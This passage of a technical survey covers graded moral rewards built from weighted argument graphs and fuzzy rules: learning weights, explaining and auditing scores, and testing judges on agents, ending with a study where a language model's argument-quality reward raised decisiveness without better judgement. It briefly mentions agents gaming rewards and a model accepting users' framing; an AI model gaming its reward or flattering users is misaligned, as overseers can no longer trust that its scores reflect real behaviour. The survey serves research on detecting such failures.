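|---|---|---|
| You promised to eat the cake | For eating | 2 |
| You would enjoy it | For eating | 2 |
| Your niece is hungry | For giving | 3 |
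| She would enjoy it | For giving | 2 |
| She stole a toy | Against giving | 3 |
| She regrets stealing it | Attenuates the theft | 2 |
| Your mother releases you from the promise | Undercuts the promise | 3 |

Without the last two facts, eating scores 2 + 2 = 4 and giving scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so you should eat the cake. Your niece's regret reduces the weight of the theft from 3 to 1, which raises giving to 4. Your mother's release cancels the promise, which lowers eating to 2. With both facts, giving scores higher, 4 to 2. With only one of them, the scores would tie and both options would be permissible.

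Alcaraz and colleagues propose four functions for a reason's final weight. Below, *w* is the reason's default weight, and "amplifiers" and "attenuators" are the final weights of the considerations that modify it.

- Additive: *w* + sum of amplifiers − sum of attenuators, but never below 0.
- Multiplicative: multiply *w* by (1 + weight) for every amplifier, and divide it by (1 + weight) for every attenuator.
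- Mixed 1: *w* × (1 + sum of amplifiers) / (1 + sum of attenuators).
- Mixed 2: let *d* be the sum of amplifiers minus the sum of attenuators. The result is *w* × (1 + *d*) if *d* is zero or more, and *w* / (1 − *d*) otherwise.

All four give 1 for the theft, since 3 − 2 and 3/(1 + 2) happen to be equal. They usually disagree, as these results for a reason with a default weight of 3 show:

| Modifiers | Additive | Multiplicative | Mixed 1 | Mixed 2 |
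|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attenuator of 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One attenuator of 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Two attenuators of 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| An amplifier of 2 and an attenuator of 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Two amplifiers of 1 | 5 | 12 | 9 | 9 |

If a reason has only attenuators, both mixed functions are the same as the h-categorizer. With the additive function, once the attenuators add up to *w*, the reason is at 0 and stronger attenuators change nothing.

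In all four functions, an undercutter with any final weight above 0 cancels its target completely, so a weight of 0.001 has the same effect as a weight of 5. This suits a promise, because your mother either releases you from it or doesn't, but it would be a mistake in a reward with graded facts. If an energy shortage undercut the complaint about heavy use, a household that was short to degree 0.01 could use as much energy as it liked without the complaint counting against it. The designer should make the shortage an attenuator, or multiply the complaint by 1 minus the shortage as DF-QuAD does.

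### The search and its results

To find the weights, Alcaraz and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by imitating natural selection. Each candidate is a list of weights from 0 to 5, one for every consideration. The population has 10 candidates, and every weight starts at 2.5. The algorithm then repeats four steps for 100 generations:

1. It scores each candidate by the number of training cases in which its weights give the right set of permissible options.
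2. It keeps some of the best candidates unchanged.
3. It replaces 40 percent of the population with offspring, each of which takes the first part of its list from one parent and the rest from another.
4. It picks a weight at random in a candidate and replaces it with a random number.

The score in the first step also has flat regions, because moving a weight from, say, 2.5 to 2.6 changes the score only if it changes a verdict. A method that followed the slope of the score would get stuck there, but a genetic algorithm doesn't need a slope.

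For their experiments, Alcaraz and colleagues generated a large random graph with five options, took random parts of it as artificial cases, and calculated the permissible options in each using one of the four functions. They then hid the weights from the algorithm, gave it 200 cases to learn from, and tested it on 300 others. With 50 considerations, it gave the right verdict in about 90 percent of the new cases. With 100, accuracy was still above 80 percent.

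They also replaced the verdicts in up to 40 percent of the training cases with random ones, which barely affected accuracy. This surprised them, and they suspected that much of the accuracy came from the structure of the graph. To check, they skipped the learning and gave every consideration the same weight.

| Function | Equal weights | Learned weights | Learned with 40% noise | Gain from learning without noise |
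|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 62.0% | 90.3% | 90.6% | 28.3 points |
| Multiplicative | 69.1% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 23.0 points |
| Mixed 1 | 72.6% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 22.1 points |
| Mixed 2 | 72.5% | 94.6% | 94.2% | 22.1 points |

Equal weights give the right verdict in 62 to 73 percent of cases. Learning the weights adds 22 to 28 percentage points, less than the 30 to 40 that Alcaraz and colleagues state. In these tests, therefore, knowing which facts are reasons, and for what, matters more than knowing their weights.

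That result helps a designer who has the right graph. In the experiments, the algorithm always received the graph that had produced the verdicts. In practice, experts would have to draw the graph, and they might leave out a reason or point an attenuator at the wrong target, which no choice of weights can fully repair. The noise test was also mild, because its errors were random and the correct verdicts outweighed them, whereas the algorithm would learn a prejudice that all the experts shared.

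### Different weights with the same verdicts

High accuracy on verdicts doesn't show that the learned weights are right. A verdict shows only which side was heavier, and many sets of weights can produce the same verdict in every case. This hardly matters if the system only has to choose the permissible option, but a graded reward depends on how much heavier that side was.

Suppose a household's comfort is a reason for its behaviour, and excessive use and heavy buying are reasons against. An expert holds that good comfort justifies either fault alone but not both together. Two designers find weights that fit:

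| | Designer 1 | Designer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of comfort | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Weight of excessive use | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Weight of heavy buying | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Score with comfort and both faults | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Score after ending excessive use | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score after ending heavy buying | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The two sets of weights give the same verdict for all eight combinations of the three reasons, so further verdicts about these reasons can't show which set is better, but agents trained with them would differ. Under the first designer's weights, a household with both faults gains 0.5 by ending either one. Under the second designer's, it gains 0.3 by ending its excessive use and 0.8 by ending its heavy buying, so it has a much stronger incentive to end the heavy buying.

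The overall scale of the weights is also arbitrary. If a judge simply adds up its weighted reasons, multiplying every weight by 10 makes its scores ten times as large but leaves all its verdicts unchanged. Those larger scores would dominate an average taken across judges.

It is also uncertain which function to use. Alcaraz and colleagues tried learning with one function from verdicts produced by another, and accuracy stayed between 92 and 96 percent. The additive function did better on the other functions' verdicts than on its own. They find this encouraging because the choice of function seems to matter little for predicting verdicts. The choice matters more for a reward, because two functions can give the same verdict by different margins.

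A designer can run the search many times and compare the results to see which weights vary a lot. A consideration that rarely decides a case may keep its starting weight of 2.5, which then means nothing. The designer can also ask experts for more than verdicts. If an expert thinks that buying 600 watt-hours is exactly as bad as using 20 percent more energy than the average, the two reasons must have equal strength at those values, which fixes the ratio of their weights. Setting one weight to 1 then fixes the scale.

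### Working backwards from final strengths

If the expert can say how strong each argument should be after accounting for all the attacks, the designer can calculate the base weights directly. Researchers call this the inverse problem because gradual semantics normally computes final strengths from base weights.

In *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics*, Oren, Yun and colleagues (2022) first posed this problem for rankings, where the goal is to find base weights that put a graph's arguments in a desired order. Their program picks a target strength for each argument that fits the ranking, then adjusts one base weight at a time by bisection. It tries the middle of a range, checks whether the resulting strength is too high or too low, and keeps the half that contains the answer. Changing one weight can alter the strengths of other arguments, so the order of the adjustments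 matters. In tests on graphs with 10 to 150 arguments, the program always found a solution when each step adjusted the argument furthest from its target in relative terms. The other four strategies for choosing the next argument sometimes failed.

The target strengths are only convenient choices, and other values would fit the ranking equally well. The resulting weights are therefore no better as a basis for rewards than weights learned from verdicts.

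The follow-up by Oren, Yun and colleagues (2022), in *Analytical Solutions for the Inverse Problem within Gradual Semantics*, replaces the search with a formula. For the h-categorizer, it is:

base weight = final strength × (1 + sum of the attackers' final strengths)

Two different sets of base weights provably never produce the same final strengths under the max-based formula, the card-based formula and others of the same general form. At most one set of weights can therefore produce a given set of exact strengths. *Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory* (2024) studies when such weights exist for a wider family of formulas.

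Take the household that uses 20 percent more energy than the average and has a shortage of weight 0.5. If an expert wants the pro to have a strength of 0.75 and its attacker a strength of 0.33, the pro needs a base weight of 0.75 × 1.33 = 1 and the attacker needs 0.33 × 1.5 = 0.5. If the expert wanted a strength of 0.9 for the pro and the same strength for the attacker, the pro would need a base weight of 1.2. Base weights can't exceed 1, so either the expert has to give up one of these strengths or the designer has to change the graph.

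DF-QuAD doesn't always allow this calculation, because a full-strength attacker can reduce its target to 0 whatever the target's base weight.

The formula can also help draw a membership function. At 12 percent above the average, the attacker's base weight is the degree of excess, 0.1, and the pro has a strength of 0.94. Suppose the expert finds 0.94 too generous and prefers 0.8. Then the attacker's strength must be 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, and its base weight must be 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. The expert evidently thinks that 12 percent is already excessive to degree 0.375, so the function should rise much faster just above the limit. Asking the expert for the pro's preferred strength at several levels of use would trace the whole curve.

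This works only if the expert can give meaningful strengths, and asking for them brings back the difficulty that pairwise comparison was supposed to avoid. An expert who answers 0.8 one day might answer 0.85 the next. At 0.85, the degree of excess would be only 0.26, so a small change in the answer can greatly change the membership function.

### Fitting membership functions to examples

With many graded examples, a program can adjust the membership functions itself. Neuro-fuzzy learning treats a fuzzy system as a small neural network whose adjustable parameters are the corners of the membership functions. For each example, the program compares the system's output with the expert's score, calculates how the output would change if each corner moved slightly, and moves the corners to reduce the error.

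Suppose the degree of fair use starts to decline at 10 percent above the average and reaches 0 at *d* = 30. A household at 20 percent is then fair to degree 0.5, but the expert gives it 0.7. Increasing *d* by 1 would raise the degree by about 0.025, so the program increases *d*. If it moves *d* to 32, the degree becomes 12/22, or about 0.55. If this were the only example, *d* would settle at about 43.

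Flat regions are a problem here too. Suppose the expert gives a household at 40 percent a score of 0.1, but the system outputs 0. A slight change in *d* doesn't affect the output, so the program can calculate the error but can't determine how to change *d* to reduce it. The curve that never reaches 0 avoids this problem. The minimum is also a poor choice for "and" here, because each example can correct only the membership function of the condition with the lowest score.

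In 2021, Sholla, Mir and Chishti published a neuro-fuzzy system for ethics in the Internet of Things, but Assadi and Inverardi count it as only a partial implementation. In *ff4ERA*, learning the rules and weights from expert feedback is still future work.

Training can also make the rules misleading to read, even if it improves the score. The program only minimizes the error, so it may stretch "fair use" to cover households that nobody would call fair if this compensates for a bad rule elsewhere. A designer can prevent the worst distortions by fixing the corners that people have agreed on, such as the start of the decline at 10 percent, and letting the program move the others only within limits that a user of the grid would accept.

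## Reading and auditing a graded judgement

A household that loses part of its reward should be able to find out why. If the judge uses a crisp graph, in which it either accepts or rejects each argument, the household only needs to know which argument defeated which. Grading adds numbers to the explanation, and anyone who wants to dispute them has to know where they came from.

### Three explanations of one reward

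Take the household that uses 20 percent more energy than the average after a shortage of degree 0.5. One judge scores it with Chaput's crisp graph of three arguments. Another uses two fuzzy rules, with the product as "and":

- If use is fair or the household was short of energy, the behaviour scores 1.
- If use is not fair and the household was not short of energy, the behaviour scores 0.

A third judge uses DF-QuAD on Chaput's graph. Its base weights are 1 for the credit ("the agent did not consume too much"), 0.5 for the complaint ("the agent used too much") and 0.5 for the excuse ("the agent had been short of energy").

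| Judge | Reward | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp graph | 1 | The excuse defeated the complaint, so the credit stands. |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.75 | The rule for a score of 1 applied to degree 0.75, and the rule for a score of 0 applied to degree 0.25. |
| Weighted graph | 0.75 | The excuse cut the complaint from 0.5 to 0.25, and the complaint then cut the credit from 1 to 0.75. |

The crisp explanation is the easiest to repeat, but it is the same for a household 12 percent above the average and one 200 percent above it. The fuzzy rules show which rule reduced the household's reward by a quarter, though the reader also needs the degrees of "not fair" and "not short" to see why that rule applied to degree 0.25. The weighted graph does the same arithmetic and also shows how the excuse affected the judgement.

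A reader can follow the whole calculation when there are only three arguments. AJAR's affordability graph has 13, and any argument with a path of attacks to the credit can affect the final number. The number alone doesn't show how much each argument affected it.

Even crisp graphs can be hard to explain. Under the common but-for test, an argument explains why the judge accepts the credit only if the judge would not accept it without that argument. Suppose the household has two excuses, a shortage and a surplus on the grid, and each defeats the complaint. If either excuse is removed, the other still protects the credit, so neither passes the test. *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) instead uses a definition of "actual cause" from research on causality, and shows that this definition always yields an explanation for an accepted argument, whereas the but-for test may not.

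### Dividing the blame among attackers

When several arguments attack one target, the target's final strength shows only their joint effect. *Measuring the Intensity of Attacks in Argumentation Graphs with Shapley Value* (Amgoud, Ben-Naim and Vesic, 2017) defines an argument's loss as its base weight minus its final strength, and divides this loss among the attacks using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. Each attack's share is the amount the loss increases when its attacker is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the attackers.

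Suppose the household's credit has a base weight of 1 and two attackers: heavy use, with a strength of 0.5, and heavy buying, with a strength of 0.1. Under the h-categorizer, the credit's final strength is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.625, so its loss is 0.375.

| Order | Loss due to heavy use | Loss due to heavy buying |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use joins first | 0.333 | 0.042 |
| Heavy buying joins first | 0.284 | 0.091 |
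| Average | 0.309 | 0.066 |

Heavy use therefore gets 82 percent of the blame. The two shares add up to the whole loss, unlike the effects of removing each attacker separately. Removing heavy use raises the credit by 0.284 and removing heavy buying raises it by 0.042, which leaves 0.049 of the loss unexplained. The gap can be much larger in a crisp graph. If two attackers can each defeat the target alone, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets any blame for a total defeat under this method, whereas the Shapley value gives each of them half.

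Amgoud and colleagues prove that no other way of dividing the whole loss satisfies both symmetry and coherence. Symmetry requires two attacks to get equal shares if they would do the same damage in every combination. Coherence requires an attack to get the same share under two semantics if it adds the same damage under both in every combination.

An action's share of the blame can differ from the incentive to stop it. Heavy buying's share is 0.066, but a household that stopped it would gain only 0.042. Under the max-based formula, which counts only the strongest attacker, the household would gain nothing, although the Shapley value would still attribute 0.045 of the loss to heavy buying.

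The 2017 method also assumes that an attack never helps its target. Some gradual semantics break this assumption, so *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) extends the measure to allow negative shares. A negative share in a reward would be a useful warning that an attack was raising the credit it was supposed to reduce.

### Tracing indirect effects

Dividing the loss among direct attackers leaves out excuses. In the example with the shortage, the complaint is the credit's only attacker, so it accounts for the whole loss of 0.25 and the excuse doesn't appear in the breakdown. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) compares four methods that cover every argument in a graph without cycles. The table shows their results for the same household under DF-QuAD.

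| Method | What it measures | Complaint | Excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The effect of having the argument in the graph | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Intrinsic removal | The same, after deleting all attacks on the argument and supports for it | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| Shapley value | The argument's average effect over all orders of joining | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| Gradient | The change in the credit per unit of the argument's base weight | −0.50 | +0.50 |

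The gradient here is a true derivative. The simple-removal figures add up to zero, even though the credit has fallen by 0.25. The intrinsic-removal figures and the Shapley values both add up to that loss here, but only the Shapley values do so in every graph without cycles.

Kampik and colleagues found that none of the four methods has every property they wanted. Only removal always matches the effect of deleting an argument, and only the gradient always matches the effect of slightly changing its weight. These two properties can conflict. In their example, one argument supports both an ally of the topic and two of its attackers. Deleting that argument raises the topic's strength from about 0.37 to 0.5, which suggests the argument is harmful. But making the argument slightly stronger also raises the topic's strength, which suggests it helps.

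The Shapley value best suits a household that wants to know where its missing quarter of credit went, because the figures add up to that quarter. The gradient is more useful to a designer who wants to know what the agent will learn, because an exploring agent mostly makes small changes. To get the effect of energy use on the credit, the designer has to multiply the gradient by the slope of the membership function. Around 20 percent above the average, each extra percentage point raises the degree of excess by 0.05 and therefore lowers the credit by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Above 30 percent, the complaint's gradient is still −0.5, but its degree no longer rises, so using more energy doesn't lower the credit any further.

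An auditor may also want to treat several arguments as one. For example, AJAR's three cons about over-consumption describe the same concern at different thresholds, and reporting each one's contribution separately would make that concern look less important. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) covers the contributions of sets of arguments.

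People often want to know why one option scored higher than another. In *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) answer this by subtracting an argument's contribution to one option from its contribution to the other. In their example, a system classifies a striped, plant-eating animal as a zebra with strength 0.875, ahead of horse and tiger at 0.5 each. Both features support "zebra", but stripes also count against "horse", so they explain why the answer is zebra and not horse. Eating plants explains why it is not tiger. Under the removal method, stripes contribute 0.125 to "zebra" and −0.25 to "horse", a difference of 0.375 in favour of "zebra".

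A reader can also ask what would have earned a better score. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) looks for changes to the base weights that would produce a desired strength or ranking. For the household's credit to reach 0.9, the complaint's base weight would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.2, which means using 14 percent more than the average. Raising the shortage's base weight from 0.5 to 0.8 would have the same effect, but the household should not be advised to make the shortage worse. The designer should therefore limit these explanations to facts that the household can and should change.

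### Keeping fuzzy rules readable

A fuzzy rule is readable only if its words mean what they seem to mean. Each input should have a few labels in the expected order, each covering a distinct range, and together they should cover every possible value. The rules should also have few conditions. Dyoub and Lisi's later system for the patient who refuses medication does well here, with three labels for each input and two conditions in each risk rule.

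Short rules can still be hard to interpret when many apply at once. The care robot that estimates distress has four inputs and 81 rules. If each reading falls between two labels, 16 rules apply and the score is a weighted average of their conclusions, so a reader may understand every rule and still be unable to explain why the score is 0.635.

Tuning can make this worse. Suppose a designer uses three labels for a household's energy purchases. "Low" applies fully up to 100 watt-hours and falls to 0 at 600, where "moderate" peaks. Between 600 and 1,100, "moderate" falls to 0 and "high" rises from 0 to 1. A purchase of 900 watt-hours is therefore moderate to degree 0.4 and high to degree 0.6.

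A program then adjusts the corners to fit an expert's scores, moving the peak of "moderate" to 1,000 watt-hours and the start of "high" to 200. The same purchase is now moderate to degree 0.89 and high to degree 0.78. Between 200 and 1,000 watt-hours, the two degrees differ by only 0.11, so the two words now mean nearly the same thing. The system may predict the expert's scores better, but a reader can no longer tell what a rule about "high" purchases covers.

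The designer can prevent this by requiring the peaks to stay a minimum distance apart and the degrees at each value to add up to 1. Comparing the errors with and without these limits shows how much accuracy is lost by keeping the curves readable. As another check, the designer can hide the labels after tuning and ask people who know the grid to name the curves.

### Checking a rule base against an expert

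Dyoub and Lisi also propose a formal check that separates verification, which looks for structural errors in the rules, from validation, which compares the rules with what experts expect.

They begin by splitting compound rules into simple ones, which turns the six rules for the patient into 12. They then draw the rules as a Petri net, a diagram with one kind of node for statements, such as "the risk is high", and another for rules. A program starts from the statements that hold, applies the rules and records every state it can reach. From this record, the designer can look for four kinds of error:

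- incompleteness, such as a condition that no input or rule can make true;
- inconsistency, where rules lead to contradictory conclusions;
- circularity, where a chain of rules leads back to its starting point;
- redundancy, where one rule repeats another or adds nothing to it.

The patient rules passed this check, but the check treats each statement as either present or absent, so it can't detect flat regions or a score that dips when it should rise.

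To validate a model, domain experts write a reference model with the inputs, rules and some scores they expect. Comparing the original model with the reference showed that the original had left out the long-term consequences of missing the medication and a rule that used them. Dyoub and Lisi added both and then tested two reference scores.

In the first case, the severely ill patient's risk is high to degree 0.72, above the 0.7 that the experts expect. In the second, the illness is medium to degree 0.9, the mental condition is good to degree 0.8, and the long-term consequences are medium to degree 0.8. The experts expect "try again later" to exceed 0.7, but the paper reports 0.64 and concludes that the model contains errors.

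The correct result is even lower. The system multiplies by a certainty factor each time it applies a rule, and the paper leaves out the last factor. Including it gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The experts' reference model has the same rules and certainty factors, so it fails its own test too. To reach 0.7, both certainty factors would have to be about 0.94. The test found a real problem in how certainty shrinks along a chain of rules, but the experts' moral judgement about the patient may be fine.

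### Whether people understand argument graphs

Chaput expects people outside AI to find argument graphs easier than rules. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* gives two reasons: a reader can see the attacks as a map, and a lawyer or resident can extend the graph by adding a node and some arrows. Chaput's page *argumentation* lists a web application for drawing such graphs. The doctors' trouble with Mycin's rules makes the expectation reasonable, but it doesn't show that graphs would have helped them, and Chaput did not test the idea with users.

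Other researchers have tested whether people judge arguments as the theory requires, and found that the excuse is the hardest part. Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, showed 1,048 people three arguments with the same structure as the household's. In one version, the arguments were that it wouldn't rain today, that the clouds meant rain, and that clouds of this type don't produce rain. Participants rated the strength of each argument from 1 to 5.

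According to the theory, the third argument defends the first, so the first should be stronger than the second and no stronger than the third. Depending on the group, only 10.3 to 16.5 percent of people rated them this way. Random ratings would fit this pattern 16 percent of the time. Seeing the graph made no significant difference. The study used only two sets of arguments, and many people may have relied on their existing beliefs about clouds. Even so, a designer should not expect residents to see at a glance that a shortage restores the household's credit.

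Graphs help more with simpler ideas. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, gave 98 students a short tutorial and then 16 sets of arguments, with or without a graph. Students rated unattacked arguments above attacked ones in 73 percent of cases with the graph and 47 percent without it. They gave every unattacked argument the top rating less often, in 57 percent of cases with the graph and 39 percent without. This favours base weights, since people evidently find some arguments weak before anyone attacks them.

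*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026) partly replicated the benefit of graphs, but found that it did not extend to defence. The paper attributes this to ordinary people and researchers having different intuitions about defence. A brief tutorial and drawing the graph oneself each improved performance on several principles. An older study, *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (2019), is more favourable to AJAR. Of the six crisp semantics it compared, grounded semantics, which AJAR uses, and CF2 semantics best predicted people's judgements.

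An auditor also has to notice mistakes. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 204 people reasoning problems with a language model's explanation, which was sometimes wrong. Some people saw the explanation as an argument graph, and others saw the same content as organised text. On verbal problems, people with the graph followed wrong answers 14 percentage points less often overall and 20 points less often on hard questions, but they found the graph more demanding and less satisfying. On visual puzzles, people liked the graph better but made worse decisions with it.

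Preference was also a poor guide in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024), where most people preferred graphs but understood text better. A designer should therefore test whether residents can find an error planted in a judge, and not just ask which format they like. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) found that users rated simple explanations of each feature's contribution above explanations that used counterfactuals or ruled out alternatives.

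These experiments compared graphs with text or other explanations, but not with if-then rules, and they did not test whether people understand final strengths. Chaput's claim therefore remains plausible but untested. Until someone tests it, the safest choice is probably to give people a short tutorial that covers excuses, then show them the graph and a written explanation together.

### Auditing a judge

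An audit can start with a single decision, such as a household's choice between two plans when it has a shortage of degree 0.5. Plan A uses 20 percent more energy than the average and buys 200 watt-hours from the national grid. Plan B uses 12 percent more than the average and buys 800 watt-hours. The judge applies DF-QuAD to a credit with two attackers: heavy use, with an importance of 1, and heavy buying, with an importance of 0.4. The shortage excuses only heavy use.

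The auditor first traces each score back to the facts.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of excessive use | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Strength of that complaint after the excuse | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Degree of heavy buying | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Strength of that complaint | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Score | 0.75 × 0.96 = 0.72 | 0.95 × 0.72 = 0.68 |

The judge rates plan A slightly higher. The next step is to change each weight a little and list the verdicts that flip, because different weights can fit the same expert verdicts equally well.

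| Change | Plan A | Plan B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of heavy use from 1 to 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.69 | A |
| Importance of heavy buying from 0.4 to 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.75 | B |
| Importance of heavy buying from 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.62 | A |
| Shortage from 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.68 | B |
| Shortage from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.69 | A |

Plan B wins if the importance of heavy buying is below about 0.34 or the shortage is below about 0.41. The designer needs a good reason for the values given to these two, but doesn't need to debate the exact importance of heavy use for this decision. Changing two weights together can reveal other points where the winning plan changes.

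The auditor should also vary the household's behaviour while keeping the weights fixed, and plot the score to find dips and flat regions. Logging every argument's strength at each step during training can help the auditor detect reward gaming, which a single trace would not show.

Finally, a domain expert should predict scores before seeing them. It is best to ask separately what score the judge will give and what score it should give. A wrong answer to the first question suggests the judge is hard to read, while a gap between the expert's two answers suggests the expert disagrees with the judge. The cases should include close calls like plans A and B, and pairs that differ in only one way. For example, an expert who predicts a higher score at 35 percent above the average than at 40 has missed the flat end of the membership function. If the expert also thinks the score should be higher at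 35 percent, the designer has a reason to change the function.

The auditor should rerun the same cases after any change. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) studies how to identify which arguments are responsible when a strength or ranking differs between two versions of a graph. This can help the auditor check whether a verdict changed because of the argument the designer meant to edit.

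## Testing whether a finer reward teaches better behaviour

An audit can show that a judge's scores match people's moral opinions, but not that agents trained on those scores behave better. Testing that requires training agents with graded and ungraded judges and comparing their behaviour. No published study appears to have done this with fuzzy or argumentation-based judges. The closest evidence comes from a maze, two toy moral tasks and the training of language models.

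### The experiment that would settle it

The simulated energy grid suits such a test, because its code is public and AJAR's judges already run in it. Four groups of agents would learn from four kinds of judge:

- a crisp judge that applies the 10 percent rule, with an exception for shortages;
- a counting judge like AJAR's, with thresholds at 10, 20 and 30 percent;
- a fuzzy judge with membership functions and a few rules;
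- a weighted judge that calculates final strengths with DF-QuAD.

The moral judge in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* would make an even cruder baseline. It gives feedback only when a robot violates an obligation, and then names the obligation and the reason for it.

The judges would need the same facts and, as far as possible, the same moral standard. If only the weighted judge accepted shortages as an excuse, its agents might behave differently for that reason alone. To isolate the effect of gradation, the experimenter could also round the weighted judge's scores to two, four and ten levels and train more agents on the rounded scores. Rounding creates ties but never reverses the order of two actions. If agents trained on four levels behaved as well as those trained on the full score, a designer could keep AJAR's staggered thresholds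 and avoid setting weights.

The experimenter would then score every agent on the same outside measures, which AJAR's tests lacked. Besides grid purchases and the spread of comfort, these could include the share of steps on which a household broke the 10 percent limit without an excuse. Excuses that a household created for itself should not count. Residents could also compare recordings of two agents without knowing which judge had trained them. Learning speed also matters, and so does the number of violations during training, because those violations affect the neighbours.

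Chance strongly affects the results of this kind of training. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference between judges of one standard deviation of the results across runs would take about 16 runs per judge, and detecting a difference half that size would take about 64. With 10 runs, the number Chaput used, one could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

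### Arguments about routes through a maze

*Argumentative Reward Learning* (Ward, Belardinelli and Toni, 2022) was an early attempt to use argumentation in reward learning, though it had no moral content. Ward and colleagues trained an agent to find a goal in a maze, using a reward learned from human preferences. They generated 100 random routes of 20 steps and treated each route as an argument. The maze was one unit wide, and two routes attacked each other if they were more than 0.2 units apart at any step. This produced 4,115 pairs of conflicting routes.

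They collected human preferences on up to 200 of these pairs and used the graph to extend them to the rest. They sorted the routes into groups in which no route attacked another, each as large as possible, and ranked the groups by the preferences between their members. One route counted as better than another if one of its groups outranked every group that contained the other. A neural network learned a reward from the resulting preferences.

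| Source of the reward | Final distance to goal, preferences not extended | Final distance to goal, preferences extended |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human preferences | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 200 human preferences | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Repeated rounds of training and new preferences | 0.76 | 0.97 |

A reward that took about 10 hours to design by hand reached 0.65. Distance is an imperfect measure, because an agent may have to move away from the goal to go around a wall, but the agents with the worst scores barely explored the maze. Extending the preferences improved results when the routes were fixed and worsened them when the agent generated new routes in each round, which surprised Ward and colleagues. They trained three agents per reward but only one reward model per setting, so a single unusually poor reward model could explain either result.

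The experiment suggests that an argument graph can make a few human judgements more useful, which might help a designer set base weights. It provides little evidence about gradation, because the arguments had no strengths and the neural network produced a continuous reward with or without the arguments.

### Belief scores from five ethical theories

*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) came closer to comparing a graded moral reward with an all-or-nothing one. In one task, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 room to fetch milk. The room contains 5 crying babies and 6 sleeping babies, and the robot comforts a crying baby or wakes a sleeping one by passing through its square. In the other task, a car on a five-lane road should avoid collisions, change lanes rarely and rescue trapped grandmothers by driving through their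 positions.

Each agent first learned the basic task. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then rated the available actions from five ethical viewpoints: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice. For each viewpoint, it divided a total belief of 1 among the actions. A formula merged these beliefs, giving less weight to viewpoints that conflicted with the others, and the merged belief in the chosen action became the agent's reward. A penalty kept the agent close to what it had already learned.

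In the milk task, a hand-made reward did better than the belief scores. But it gave 1 point for each crying baby and took away 1 for each sleeping one, so it trained the agent directly on what the experiment measured. The language model also made spatial mistakes, sometimes sending the robot through a sleeping baby's square even though its output had described this as wrong and another route was just as short. In the driving task, the hand-made reward led to many rescues but also to excessive collisions and lane changes. The belief scores balanced these outcomes better, and the agent trained on them made more rescues than one trained on simulated human choices.

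Dubey and colleagues compared their reward, which merges the viewpoints' beliefs, with an all-or-nothing reward, which gives 1 to the action that wins a vote among the viewpoints. The merged beliefs led to better results on most of the moral goals, though not on lane changes, and the number of grandmothers rescued was similar under both methods. The merged beliefs also did better on most goals than two other graded rewards, the average belief and the highest belief, so the advantage may come from how the formula handles disagreement and not from gradation.

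The scores also measure confidence in an action, not how right it is. Because they always add up to 1, four equally terrible actions get 0.25 each, and so do four equally good ones. A fuzzy judge could give the terrible actions 0 and the good ones 1.

### Better arguments without better judgement

A reward can be finely graded and still measure the wrong thing. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet tested whether rewarding a language model for good moral arguments would improve its moral judgement. They trained Google's small Gemma-4 4B model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels, asking it to argue each one from five ethical viewpoints.

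For every prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and judged all 28 pairs in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. A statistical model estimated each argument's strength from the results. The reward was this strength minus a penalty for length.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
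| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, using words like "must" and "should" more often, but it didn't judge better. A researcher who checked only the reward and the consistency of the verdicts would have thought the training had worked. The failure wasn't due to an obviously bad judge, since before training the model agreed with human ratings of argument quality 78.5 percent of the time when it preferred the same argument in both orders.

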